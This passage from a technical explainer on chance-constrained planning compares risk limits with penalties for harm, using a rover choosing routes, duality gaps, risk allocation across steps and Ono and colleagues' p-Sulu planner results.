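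Such models are least reliable for rare events. The Stanford slides give 90%, 95% and 99% as the usual levels of confidence and call 99.9% "meaningless" unless the planner is sure about the probabilities of extreme outcomes. Suppose a planner leaves out a breakdown that happens once in 500 runs and always makes the agent late. A plan designed for 5% lateness is then late 5.2% of the time, which hardly matters, but one designed for 0.1% is late 0.3% of the time, three times the limit.

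Even with a correct model, the calculation can be difficult. Cohen, Shimony and Weiss (2015) note in *Estimating the Probability of Meeting a Deadline in Hierarchical Plans* that service contracts often promise a response time in a set share of cases, such as 95%. In their example, each of five tasks takes 1 time unit with probability 1/4 and 4 units with probability 3/4. Two tasks run in parallel, and the other three follow one at a time. The plan finishes within 13 units about 60% of the time, and the shortest deadline that satisfies a 5% limit on lateness is 16 units, the worst case.

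That example takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. Cohen and colleagues explain that computing the exact probability is NP-hard even when the tasks run one after another, so no known method is fast on every large plan. They also give an approximation method whose running time grows only moderately as the user demands more accuracy. A user can therefore check a 5% limit to within, say, half a percentage point, but an error of that size would be too large for checking a 0.1% limit.

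If a safe policy can meet a limit on lateness, the limit has another advantage, which is that the agent gains nothing by hurrying further. Reducing the probability of lateness from 9% to 2% always increases the agent's reward under a lateness penalty, but not under a 10% limit. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling on an option that is good enough. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) related this idea to a model that maximizes a probability. A limit on lateness also applies the idea to the probability itself, which only has to be good enough.

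### Severity

A chance constraint does not account for how bad a violation is. Under a 2% limit on harm, a route with a 1.9% chance of destroying the rover passes, while one with a 2.1% chance of scratching a lens fails. Similarly, a limit on the probability of lateness treats one minute late the same as half an hour late, as does a single fixed penalty.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of recovering from a bad outcome. They concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". In the heating-oil problem, for example, a chance constraint limits how often the company runs short but ignores the size of the shortage and the cost of emergency supplies. Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response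 to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, replied that their critics had condemned the whole method on the basis of a simple, artificial example and had analysed even that incorrectly. Whoever was right about the example, the basic constraint does not include the cost of recovery, even when the planner knows it.

One alternative is to limit average harm. The US rule for space launches, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, measures collective risk to the public as an expected number of casualties. On this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties counts the same as a one-in-10,000 chance of one casualty.

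### Using up the risk allowance

A chance constraint also does not penalize risk below the limit. When more risk brings more reward, the best permitted policy tends to take as much risk as the limit allows. The Stanford slides show this with a portfolio of ten assets. Without a limit, the portfolio with the highest average return earns 10.66% and has a 20.3% probability of losing money. With a 5% limit on that probability, the best portfolio earns 7.51% and has exactly a 5.0% probability of losing money.

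The rover does the same when it takes the middle route. Per 1,000 drives, it arrives late 50 fewer times than on the careful route but damages 19 more instruments. Some owners would accept that. But the rover would still choose the middle route if it arrived late 19.9% of the time instead of 15%, and it would then damage 19 more instruments per 1,000 drives to avoid one late arrival.

The obvious fix is to keep the limit and add a penalty for harm below it. If the rover compares the permitted routes using the penalties L and H, it takes the middle route only if H is less than about 2.63L. In the version where the middle route prevents just one late arrival, any H above L/19 keeps the rover on the careful route. Even a very rough estimate of H is therefore enough to prevent the worst trades between damage and lateness.

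This brings back the difficulty of choosing H, but the limit makes mistakes less serious. If H is much too low, the probability of harm is still at most 2%. If H was right for ordinary days but soft ground has made the careful route slow, the limit still rules out the shortcut. The reply therefore answers the complaint about trivial gains, provided the limit applies to harm. If the limit is on lateness and only the shortcut meets it, a secondary cost has no effect.

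British safety regulation has a similar structure. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes an unacceptable region of risk, a broadly acceptable one and a tolerable one between them. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is also "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so a company there has to do more than stay under the upper limit.

### When a forecast seems to make things worse

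Ignoring harm below the limit can also make information appear to have negative value. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which a chance-constrained planner appears to do worse after receiving information, and worse still if the information is perfect.

For example, suppose a rover can take a track that has no risk of harm on nine days in ten and a 20% probability of harm on the tenth, for an average of 2%. The track makes the rover late 2% of the time. Without a forecast, the rover meets its 2% limit on harm by taking the track every day. If a perfect forecast identifies the dangerous days, and the limit must hold each day given the forecast, the rover has to take the careful route one day in ten. Its lateness rises from 2% to 3.8%, and its probability of harm falls from 2% to 0.01%. A planner that scores only punctuality would rate this result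 as worse, although most owners would welcome it.

The effect depends on which probability the designer limits. Charnes and colleagues distinguish between total probability, averaged over everything that might happen, and conditional probability, given what the agent has observed. If the rover's limit applies to total probability, a forecast can't make the rover less punctual, because the rover can ignore it. But the rover may take the track on a day when the forecast implies a 20% probability of harm. For an agent that learns about hazards as it works, a conditional limit gives better protection.

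Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, disputed Blau's wider conclusions. A later attempt to remove the dilemma gave the planner a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to every outcome. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* objects that this replaces the original problem with a different one, so it does not refute Blau's example.

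### Limits per drive, per mission and per fleet

A 2% limit means little until the designer says what it covers. For example, ten rovers might each make 50 drives, all equally risky and independent of one another.

| The 2% limit covers | Highest harm probability per drive | Probability of any harm in one rover's mission | Probability of any harm in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drive | 2% | 63.6% | 99.996% |
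| Each rover's mission | 0.04% | 2% | 18.3% |
| The whole fleet | 0.004% | 0.2% | 2% |

With a limit per drive, a rover can comply on every drive and still be more likely than not to suffer damage during its mission. With a 2% limit per mission, even the careful route is too dangerous for daily use, because its 0.1% probability of harm per drive reaches the limit after 20 drives and adds up to 4.9% over 50. A limit on a whole mission is a joint chance constraint, and a planner has to divide the allowed risk among the drives.

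Regulators face the same choice. According to the website PolicyRisk, the US limit for a launch is 0.0001 expected casualties among the uninvolved public. An operator that launched 200 times a year at this limit would cause an average of 0.02 casualties a year, and doubling the launches would double that average. In 2016 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gave launch and reentry separate risk budgets, so a vehicle that does both has two budgets.

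Software agents can quickly reach the scale of a fleet. At a limit of 0.1% per task, an agent that completes a million tasks a day could cause harm 1,000 times a day without breaking its limit.

### Who should set the limit

The people who benefit from punctuality are often not the people who would suffer the harm. In the example from Ono and colleagues, the passengers set both limits. That is reasonable for the risk of flying into a storm, which they bear themselves, but less reasonable for risks to people on the ground, who gain nothing from an early arrival. A customer can decide how often a late delivery is acceptable, but the people at risk, or someone accountable to them, should have a say in the limit on harm.

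British nuclear regulation offers one model. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its guidance on tolerable risk after Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Layfield said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public lacked the information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses. Publishing a numerical risk limit also lets the regulated industry challenge it. The FAA's *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, for example, includes an advisory committee's recommendation to review the risk criteria for US launch licensing.

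The familiarity of limits such as 5% and 1% in statistics is a poor reason to accept a 5% chance of losing a rover. Hogan and colleagues examined published applications of chance constraints and found little evidence that people used them with the necessary care. To give the consultation a starting point, a designer can begin with the number of drives in the whole programme and the amount of damage that its owners and the people at risk would accept. For ten rovers making 50 drives each, a 2% limit per drive allows an average of ten damaging drives. If the owners would accept an average of only one, the limit has to be 0.2% per drive. The middle route doesn't meet that limit, so the rovers would have to take the careful route and would be late on one drive in five. The owners should know this before they agree to the limit.

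## When a penalty and a chance constraint give the same behaviour

A designer can convert a limit on the probability of harm into a penalty for harm, and under some conditions the rover then drives exactly as it would under the limit. The conversion works because a probability is the average of a yes-or-no score. Suppose the rover must be late as rarely as possible within a risk limit of δ:

minimize P(late) subject to P(harm) ≤ δ.

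The Lagrangian of this problem replaces the limit with a charge of λ per unit of probability above δ, and a refund at the same rate below it:

P(late) + λ × (P(harm) − δ).

The term λδ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The remaining terms, P(late) + λ × P(harm), are the average loss of a rover penalized 1 for lateness and λ for harm. The Lagrange multiplier λ is therefore the ratio of the harm penalty to the lateness penalty, H/L.

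Suppose that at some ratio of H to L, the policy with the lowest average loss causes harm on exactly 2% of drives. No other policy that meets a 2% limit can be late less often, because with less lateness and no more harm it would have a lower average loss. Minimising average loss therefore also gives the best policy under the limit.

Every penalty matches a limit set at the rate of harm the penalty produces, but some limits have no matching penalty. A match exists when extra risk brings diminishing returns, a condition mathematicians call convexity. For example, a rover with a speed control instead of three routes might be late on 20/(1 + x)% of drives at a speed that causes harm on x% of them. The first percentage point of harm cuts lateness from 20% to 10%, and the second cuts it only to 6.7%. When harm is at 2%, a small further increase in harm reduces lateness by about 2.2 times as much.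 If the designer sets H at 2.2L, the rover speeds up until harm reaches 2%.

Climate economists have tried the same conversion. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes how Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz compared two methods. One meets a temperature target at the lowest cost, and the other replaces the target with a penalty for risk. In an updated model of the economy and the climate, the two methods gave nearly equivalent outcomes. They also found that known damage to agriculture, labour productivity and health explains 58% of the risk captured by a 2°C target with a 65% safety level.

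A rover's owner could similarly check a risk limit by looking at the trade-off it implies. If a 2% limit implies that one damaged rover is as bad as 2.2 late arrivals, but a repair costs as much as ten late arrivals, the limit is too loose.

### A route that no penalty selects

The three routes to the shelter have increasing returns to risk. Moving from the careful route to the middle one adds 1.9 percentage points of harm and removes 5 points of lateness, or 2.6 points of lateness for each point of harm. Moving from the middle route to the shortcut removes 4.3 points of lateness for each point of harm, so if the first move is worth the risk, the second is worth it even more.

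With penalties, the middle route beats the careful one only if H is below 2.63L and beats the shortcut only if H is above 4.33L, so no ratio of H to L makes it the best choice. Yet it is the best single route under a 2% limit on the probability of harm. If it were late on 12% of drives instead of 15%, penalties would make it the best choice for any H between 3.33L and 4.21L.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a mathematical example of the same failure in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. The task is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. As x increases, cos(x) falls and sin(x) rises, so the answer is the largest x that the limit allows. With a limit of 0.6, the smallest possible cos(x) is 0.8.

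A designer who uses a penalty instead minimizes cos(x) + c·sin(x) for some coefficient c. Over this range the sum rises and then falls, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the lowest point is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, it is at x = 0, which is well within the limit but makes cos(x) as large as possible. For a limit of 0.6, the usual formula for the Lagrange multiplier gives c = 0.75, but with that coefficient the correct x maximizes the sum.

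A penalty can avoid this problem if it applies only to the probability above the limit, for example M × max(P(harm) − 2%, 0). The middle route then incurs no penalty for harm, and a rover that must pick one route takes the middle one whenever M is above 4.33L. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods of this kind from their criticism. But a designer cannot apply such a penalty one drive at a time, because it depends on the probability of harm, and a single drive shows only whether harm occurred.

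### Mixing the routes

The simple penalty fails in both examples because the agent has to settle on one option. Suppose the rover takes the shortcut on a share q of its drives, chosen at random, and the careful route on the rest. It is then damaged on 0.1% + q × 4.9% of drives. This reaches 2%, the same rate as on the middle route, when q is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. The rover is then late on 13% of drives, compared with 15% on the middle route.

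The Lagrangian gives this figure too. For a policy that meets the limit, the penalty term is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is no greater than the policy's lateness. Its minimum over all policies, for any non-negative multiplier λ, is therefore a lower bound on lateness within the limit. The highest of these bounds is 13.0%, at λ = 3.67. A rover restricted to one route cannot reduce its lateness below 15% within the limit. This two-point difference is called the duality gap, and mixing routes closes it.

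Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes in general, assuming that rewards are bounded, the agent may randomize, and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Total reward and total harm are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, a third has the average of their shares, and therefore the average of their rewards and harms. A graph of the best achievable reward against the risk limit therefore has no dents like the one that prevents a penalty from selecting the middle route.

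The theorem applies to discounted totals, but on a mission of limited length the designer can cancel the discount by scaling up each later step's score. Paternain and colleagues also show that the result holds approximately for neural networks, with an error bound that grows as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

The result depends on knowing the probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range and the agent must plan for the worst case. The gap in that example is above zero unless the range shrinks to a single value. Rover designers rarely have exact probabilities, so they can't assume that a matching penalty exists, even if the rover may randomize.

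### Why the right penalty may still not help

When the gap is zero, the right multiplier gives the correct value for the best achievable lateness, but it may not produce the right behaviour. At the exact threshold of about 3.67L, the careful route, the shortcut and every mixture of the two have the same average loss. The solution to the constrained problem is one of these tied policies, but the penalty does not favour it over the others, so a rover with that penalty could take the shortcut every day and cause harm on 5% of drives.

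The same four researchers who proved the zero gap made this point two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. It can achieve this by choosing each move with a fair coin toss.

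Suppose a designer gives the agent 1 point for each step at the base and picks a fixed reward for each region. If both rewards are below 1, the agent returns to the base every other step, so it spends only half its time in the two regions, which together need two-thirds. If either reward is above 1, the agent stays permanently in a region with the highest reward. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so maximising reward doesn't determine what the agent does.

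Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be common. An ordinary reward problem always has a best policy without randomness, but the best policies in a constrained problem often require randomness. When they do, the right penalty leaves several policies tied for best.

Their solution is to keep changing the penalty for harm while the agent works, so that it switches between policies. (Many training algorithms adjust a multiplier in a similar way.) For the rover, each drive without damage would lower the penalty a little, and each drive with damage would raise it 49 times as much. Once the penalty fell below 3.67L, the rover would take the shortcut every day until it damaged an instrument. It would then usually drive carefully until it had made 49 drives without damage, counting those before the accident, and go back to the shortcut. In the long run it would meet the 2% limit and be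 late on about 13% of drives.

### Limits that allow occasional recklessness

A rover that mixes its routes takes the shortcut on 39% of its drives, and the probability of harm on the shortcut is two and a half times the permitted level. Of every 1,000 drives, 20 damage the rover, and 19 of those are on the shortcut. The designer may not have meant to allow this.

If the only possible harm is to the owner's instruments, there is a good case for choosing the route at random. The owner pays for the same number of repairs as with the middle route and has 20 fewer late arrivals. But if the rover could hit a person, anyone standing near the shortcut is exposed to a 5% risk, even though the average over all drives is 2%. After an accident, an investigator would also find that the rover could have taken a route with a 2% risk but had picked a more dangerous one at random.

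Like a forecast, the coin toss changes the probability of harm, from 2% to either 5% or 0.1%. Whether the rover complies therefore depends on whether the limit applies to the total probability before the toss or the conditional probability once the rover knows its route.

Even if randomness is banned, a policy can use any irrelevant detail in place of a coin flip. For example, a rover could follow a fixed rule of taking the shortcut whenever the seconds on its clock read less than 23. It would then take the shortcut on 38% of drives and keep the probability of harm just under 2%.

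Even a limit that applies in every situation can allow coin tosses. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a constraint that requires a high enough probability of staying safe for a set number of steps from any safe state. They prove, under mild assumptions, that there is always a best policy that tosses a weighted coin between at most two actions in each state. The constraint allows this because it applies before the toss, so it limits the average risk of the two actions. If the permitted risk is zero, the agent doesn't need coin tosses, because averaging cannot make a risky action acceptable.

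This example compares three versions of a 2% limit. As before, soft ground closes the middle route on one day in ten and makes 90% of careful drives late on those days.

| The 2% limit applies to | Ordinary days | Soft-ground days | Late overall | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average over all days | Shortcut on 32% of drives | Shortcut on every drive | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| Each kind of day, before the coin toss | Shortcut on 39% of drives | Shortcut on 39% of drives | 17.3% | 2.0% |
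| Each drive, after the choice of route | Middle route | Careful route | 22.5% | 1.8% |

With a limit on the average, the rover takes the risky shortcut on the days when it prevents the most lateness. This is efficient, but the rover is always reckless when it is under the most time pressure. A limit on each drive prevents this, but results in 95 more late arrivals per 1,000 drives. The limit on each drive is the better choice when the harm falls on people who have not agreed to it, while the limit on the average is usually better when the harm is damage to the owner's equipment.

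Shen and colleagues also show that, for trained agents, a mixture of two policies does better than the best single policy without randomness if each extra unit of permitted risk brings more reward than the last. The rover's routes follow the same pattern. Their method trains policies at many different risk limits, then calculates which two to mix and in what proportion. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, it improved the performance of existing algorithms under the same safety limits.

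Some systems cannot mix policies. A phone with room for only a half-size neural network, for example, can't run the full-size network half the time. A designer who uses a penalty for such a system must hope that the trade-off has no dents near the limit.

### The cost of finding the right penalty

Even when a matching penalty exists, finding it can take the designer many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. They started with one penalty coefficient that left 25% of the parameters in use and another that left 85%, then repeatedly halved the interval between them. Getting within one percentage point of the target took seven complete training runs. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training can reach the target in a single run.

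In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more, so none hit the 70% target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a method that adjusts the coefficient, 15 hit the target. That method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest.

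The second result, from the experiment, shows only that the right penalty was hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a finer search between coefficients of 1 and 2.15 might well find one that works. The cosine example goes further, showing that the right penalty may not exist.

They also argue that penalties make it easy to weaken a requirement without anyone noticing. If a team under pressure to speed up its rovers lowers H from 10 to 7, the change looks like routine tuning. Raising the risk limit from 2% to 5% has an obvious meaning, and someone can object to it.

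Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better, and that fixed penalties are often adequate. Constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge, and their method solves the cosine example only with extra damping. A model that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data, though a penalty has the same weakness. By this standard, a designer could reasonably use a penalty for lateness and a constraint for harm if the deadline is a preference and safety is a requirement.

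### Information worth less than nothing

Even when a penalty and a limit make the rover drive the same way, information can have opposite values under the two. The track described earlier has no risk of harm on nine days in ten and a 20% risk on the tenth. Taking it makes the rover late 2% of the time, and the risk of harm each day, given that day's forecast, must not exceed 2%. The rover now gets a rough forecast that identifies half of the dangerous days and never gives a false alarm.

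| Forecast | Late | Harm | Average loss with L = 1, H = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.120 |
| Rough | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.079 |
| Perfect | 3.8% | 0.01% | 0.039 |

Under both the limit and these penalties, the rover takes the careful route when the forecast predicts danger and the track otherwise. With penalties, each better forecast reduces the average loss. But the rover with a limit is scored only on lateness, so the rough forecast worsens its score by 0.9 percentage points and the perfect one by 1.8. This is the same order as in Blau's example.

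The difference affects behaviour if the rover can choose whether to inspect the track with a camera before each drive. A rover that minimizes lateness under the limit would do best to leave the camera off, because it can use the track every day only as long as it does not know which days are dangerous.

Here the forecast is valuable and the score leaves out its benefit, but that isn't always the case. Suppose the track has a 1.9% risk of harm on half of the days and a 2.1% risk on the others. Without a forecast, the average risk is 2% and the rover takes the track every day. With a perfect forecast, it must take the careful route on the 2.1% days. Lateness rises from 2% to 11%, while harm falls from 2% to 1%. With L = 1 and H = 5, the average loss rises from 0.12 to 0.16. Unless harm is at least nine times as bad as lateness, the forecast makes things worse by the owner's own standards.

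Decision theorists connect this problem to the independence axiom, a basic assumption of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when both come with the same chance of some third outcome. A chance constraint violates this. Under a 2% limit, the rover prefers the middle route to the careful one. But suppose both routes carry a 10% chance that a blockage will force the rover onto the shortcut. The total probability of harm is then 2.3% with the middle route and 0.6% with the careful one, so the limit allows only the careful route and the preference reverses.

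Hogan and colleagues based their criticism on a related distinction, between mathematical and economic equivalence. They argued that a planner who replaces a model that includes the cost of recovery with a chance constraint loses much of the model's practical usefulness. The rover with a camera shows how this can happen. It takes the same routes under the limit as under the penalties, but only the penalties give it a reason to inspect the track.

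Charnes and Cooper rejected both attacks. In their comment on Blau's dilemma, they complained that Blau had hinted at broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them. They also complained about a faulty example, which Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, dismissed as tangential to their own analysis. An error in one example would not vindicate the method, since the arithmetic for the track needs only two routes and a forecast.

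The limit on total probability is a stronger defence. It lets the rover ignore any forecast, but it also lets the rover take the track on a day it knows is dangerous. LaValle (1986) compared the best achievable results under different assumptions about what the planner knows in *On Information-Augmented Chance-Constrained Programs*.

In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) tried to remove the dilemma with a utility function. LaValle objected that this changes the problem, and Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) offered a counterexample to part of the argument. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau re-examined the exchange and used a numerical example to illustrate the difficulty of explaining the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

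The two tracks support LaValle's objection. On the first, a rover with L = 1 and H = 5 follows the same routes as one with a 2% limit. On the second, the rover with penalties ignores the forecast and takes the track every day, including days when the risk is 2.1%, which the limit forbids. The penalties restore the value of information, but they don't enforce the limit on the second track.

A designer who wants to keep a limit on each drive can make inspection compulsory. Adding a harm penalty below the limit also helps. With H at 5L, the rover would choose to switch on its camera at the first track, because doing so cuts the average loss from 0.12 to 0.039. It would still leave the camera off at the second track, which is the right choice under its owner's penalties.

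## Planning under a risk limit in spacecraft and rovers

A designer choosing among three routes can look up each one's probability of harm in a table. A real mission has hundreds of moves, each affected by how the earlier ones turned out, and the risk limit applies to the mission as a whole. Planners for spacecraft and rovers therefore divide the permitted risk among the moves.

### Adding up the risk of many steps

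Planning programs work best with quantities that add up from step to step. A mission's driving time is the sum of the times for its parts, so a planner can start at the destination and work backwards, finding the quickest move from each position. The probability of harm doesn't add up like this. Two independent drives that each have a 10% probability of harm have a 19% probability of harm between them. Adding 10% and 10% double-counts the 1% of missions in which both drives cause harm.

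If the steps are not independent, the overlap is harder to calculate. A vehicle that the wind has pushed off course will probably still be off course a moment later, so the planner would need the joint distribution of the vehicle's positions at every step. Boole's inequality avoids this by ignoring the overlap. For two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

Repeating the argument for N steps gives

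P(harm at any step) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N,

where p₁ is the probability of harm at the first step, and so on. If a planner keeps this sum at or below 2%, the mission meets a 2% limit whether or not the steps are independent.

The sum equals the true probability of harm when harm can happen at only one step in any run, for example because the first crash ends the mission. Ono and colleagues point out that it is least accurate when all the steps fail together. If ten equally risky steps always fail together, the true probability is a tenth of the sum. For independent steps, the error is small when the limit is small. If the sum is 1%, the true probability is more than 0.995%. But for 50 independent drives, each with a 2% risk of harm, the sum is 100% and the true probability is 63.6%.

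### Moving risk to where it saves time

The simplest way to divide a mission's risk limit is to give every step the same share. Ono and colleagues use a racing car to show why this is wasteful. The driver wants the fastest lap while keeping the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1%. With equal shares, the car keeps the same distance from the wall all the way round. A good driver instead cuts close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stays well away on the straight, where driving closer would gain nothing.

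*Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) describes a planner that finds such a division automatically. The planner starts with equal shares and finds the best path that respects them. It then checks how much risk the path takes at each step. It takes some of the unused risk from steps that use less than their share and divides it among the steps that use all of theirs. It plans again with the new shares, and repeats this process until the path stops improving. The old path still fits the new shares, so no round makes the plan worse.

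Suppose a rover has 60 minutes until sunset and a 2% limit on the probability of hitting a rock. It crosses a plain and then a boulder field. Its sideways position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre. On the plain, the direct path passes 3 metres from the nearest rock. In the boulder field, every metre of clearance adds 10 minutes of detours. The rest of the drive takes 38 minutes.

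| | Risk on the plain | Risk in the boulder field | Clearance from boulders | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of 1% | 0.135% | 1% | 2.33 m | 61.3 minutes |
| After moving unused risk | 0.135% | 1.865% | 2.08 m | 58.8 minutes |

The plain needs a risk allowance of only 0.135%, so the planner moves the other 0.865% to the boulder field. The rover can then pass 25 centimetres closer to the boulders and arrive before sunset.

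Some later planners choose the shares together with the path, so they can also lower the risk taken on the plain. Passing 4 metres from the nearest rock there would allow enough extra risk among the boulders to save about 17 seconds. This would be worthwhile if the wider path added less than 17 seconds.

The rover's actual risk has increased from about 1.1% to 2%, though its limit has not changed. The extra risk gets it to shelter before dark. But a planner that minimizes driving time would make the same change with three hours of daylight left, to save two and a half minutes. The limit caps the risk from hurrying but doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. If the owner cares only about arriving before sunset, the planner should treat sunset as a deadline and use any spare time to reduce risk.

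### Timed goals in the p-Sulu planner

The p-Sulu planner, which Ono and colleagues built for missions such as the flight from Provincetown to Bedford, combines risk allocation with a timetable. The user lists events, such as take-off and arrival, and sets the minimum and maximum times between them. The user also lists "episodes", which each require the vehicle to be in a certain region at the start, at the end or throughout. Each episode falls under exactly one risk limit, so the user can set one limit for missed goals and a stricter one for flying into a storm. The planner returns the steering commands and a time for every event.

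The planner searches in three layers. The outer layer chooses the times of the events, the middle layer chooses which side of each obstacle to pass on, and the inner layer finds the optimal path and risk allocation for those choices. The inner layer converts each share of risk into a safety margin, as in the formula for a deadline, by requiring the vehicle's average position to be at least z standard deviations from the boundary. The method requires every limit to be 50% or less, which rules out the range where an erratic plan can look better than a steady one.

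Ono and colleagues compared p-Sulu with Sulu, an earlier planner that ignores uncertainty. On a course with obstacles, two waypoints and a 15-minute deadline, Sulu's path left no margin and hit an obstacle in 94.1% of simulated runs. With risk limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, p-Sulu's paths hit an obstacle in 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095% of runs, respectively.

On three simulated passenger flights, which had to last between 13 and 15 minutes, the probability of entering a no-fly zone was limited to 0.01%. Sulu's routes entered one 23% to 37% of the time, and p-Sulu's did so less than 0.003% of the time. The safer routes scored 11% to 14% higher on a measure roughly proportional to fuel use. Another simulation had a Japanese cargo craft approach the International Space Station with an 80-minute deadline and two risk limits of 0.5% each. Sulu's path almost always failed, while p-Sulu met both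 limits using only 0.2% more fuel.

A stricter risk limit sometimes worsens the plan much more than this. In an indoor test, a vehicle could go straight to its goal through a narrow gap or take a detour around an obstacle. With a 10% limit, it took the gap, and the objective that the planner minimizes was 1.21. With a 1% limit, it took the detour, and the objective tripled to 3.64. Tightening the limit to 0.1% raised the objective only to 3.84, because the 1% limit had already forced the detour. A user who sees only the first increase might conclude that a 0.1% limit is impractical.

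Dividing the risk well made a clear difference when Ono and colleagues placed an obstacle at random 100 times and set a 1% limit:

| Method | Average probability of failure | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized shares of risk | 0.96% | 0.666 |
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 |
| Planning with 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 |

When the permitted risk was divided into equal shares, the vehicle used only about a fiftieth of it, and its path scored 9% worse on the planner's objective. The sampling method, which estimates the probability of failure from 100 simulated disturbances, produced the best-scoring paths, but their probability of failure was 12 times the limit.

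### The same obstacle with a penalty

Ono and colleagues also ran a planner that penalized entering the obstacle instead of limiting the risk of entering it. They again placed the obstacle at random 100 times and used a simplified model of the vehicle to keep the calculation manageable.

| Penalty | Average path length | Lowest probability of failure | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
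| 10 | 1.54 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.57 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.2% |

With a penalty of 1, the planner always planned a path straight through the obstacle, because a detour would have added more than the penalty to the total it was minimizing. With a penalty of 10, it went around some obstacles and through others. With a penalty of 100, the probability of failure still ranged from 0.9% to 12.2%, depending on where the obstacle was.

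As with the soft ground, a penalty that works in one situation fails in another. A designer who knew where the obstacle was could have tuned the penalty to it, but a vehicle that plans its own route will meet obstacles that nobody has tuned the penalty for.

The test is weaker evidence for another of the paper's claims, that heavy penalties often make a planner too cautious. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 lengthened the average path by only 2%, and the average risk was still three times the 1% limit used for the other planners. A penalty of 1,000 might have produced safe paths that were only slightly longer, but Ono and colleagues didn't report results for one. They accept that penalties are useful when the user cares mainly about the consequences of failure.

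### A penalty whose size depends on the limit

The p-Sulu planner plans one main path and corrects small deviations from it. A lander that the wind may blow hundreds of metres off course needs a policy that gives an action for every position it might reach. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) computes such a policy in advance, so the spacecraft only has to look up its next action in a table.

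Their method has four steps:

1. Give each time step a score of 1 if the vehicle is in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise. By Boole's inequality, the mission meets its limit if the average total score is no higher than the limit.
2. Choose a penalty λ for each point of this score and add it to the ordinary costs. Then work backwards from the last step to find the policy with the lowest average total.
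3. Work backwards again to find that policy's average score.
4. If the score is above the limit, raise λ. If it is below, lower λ. Repeat until the gap between a λ that is too low and one that is high enough is very small, then use the policy from the higher one.

Before the search, the program checks whether the best policy with no penalty already meets the limit. It also finds the lowest average score any policy can achieve. If that score is above the limit, the program reports that the problem is infeasible.

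So the solver uses a penalty for harm, λ, but it searches for the right size, so nobody has to guess it. If soft ground makes a fixed penalty too small to keep a rover off the shortcut, the rover can repeat the search for the new conditions, find a large enough λ, and stay on the careful route.

Like a penalty, the search cannot choose the middle route to the shelter, because no λ selects it. With a 2% limit, the search returns the careful route, although the middle route also meets the limit and is late less often.

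### Landing on Mars and the Moon

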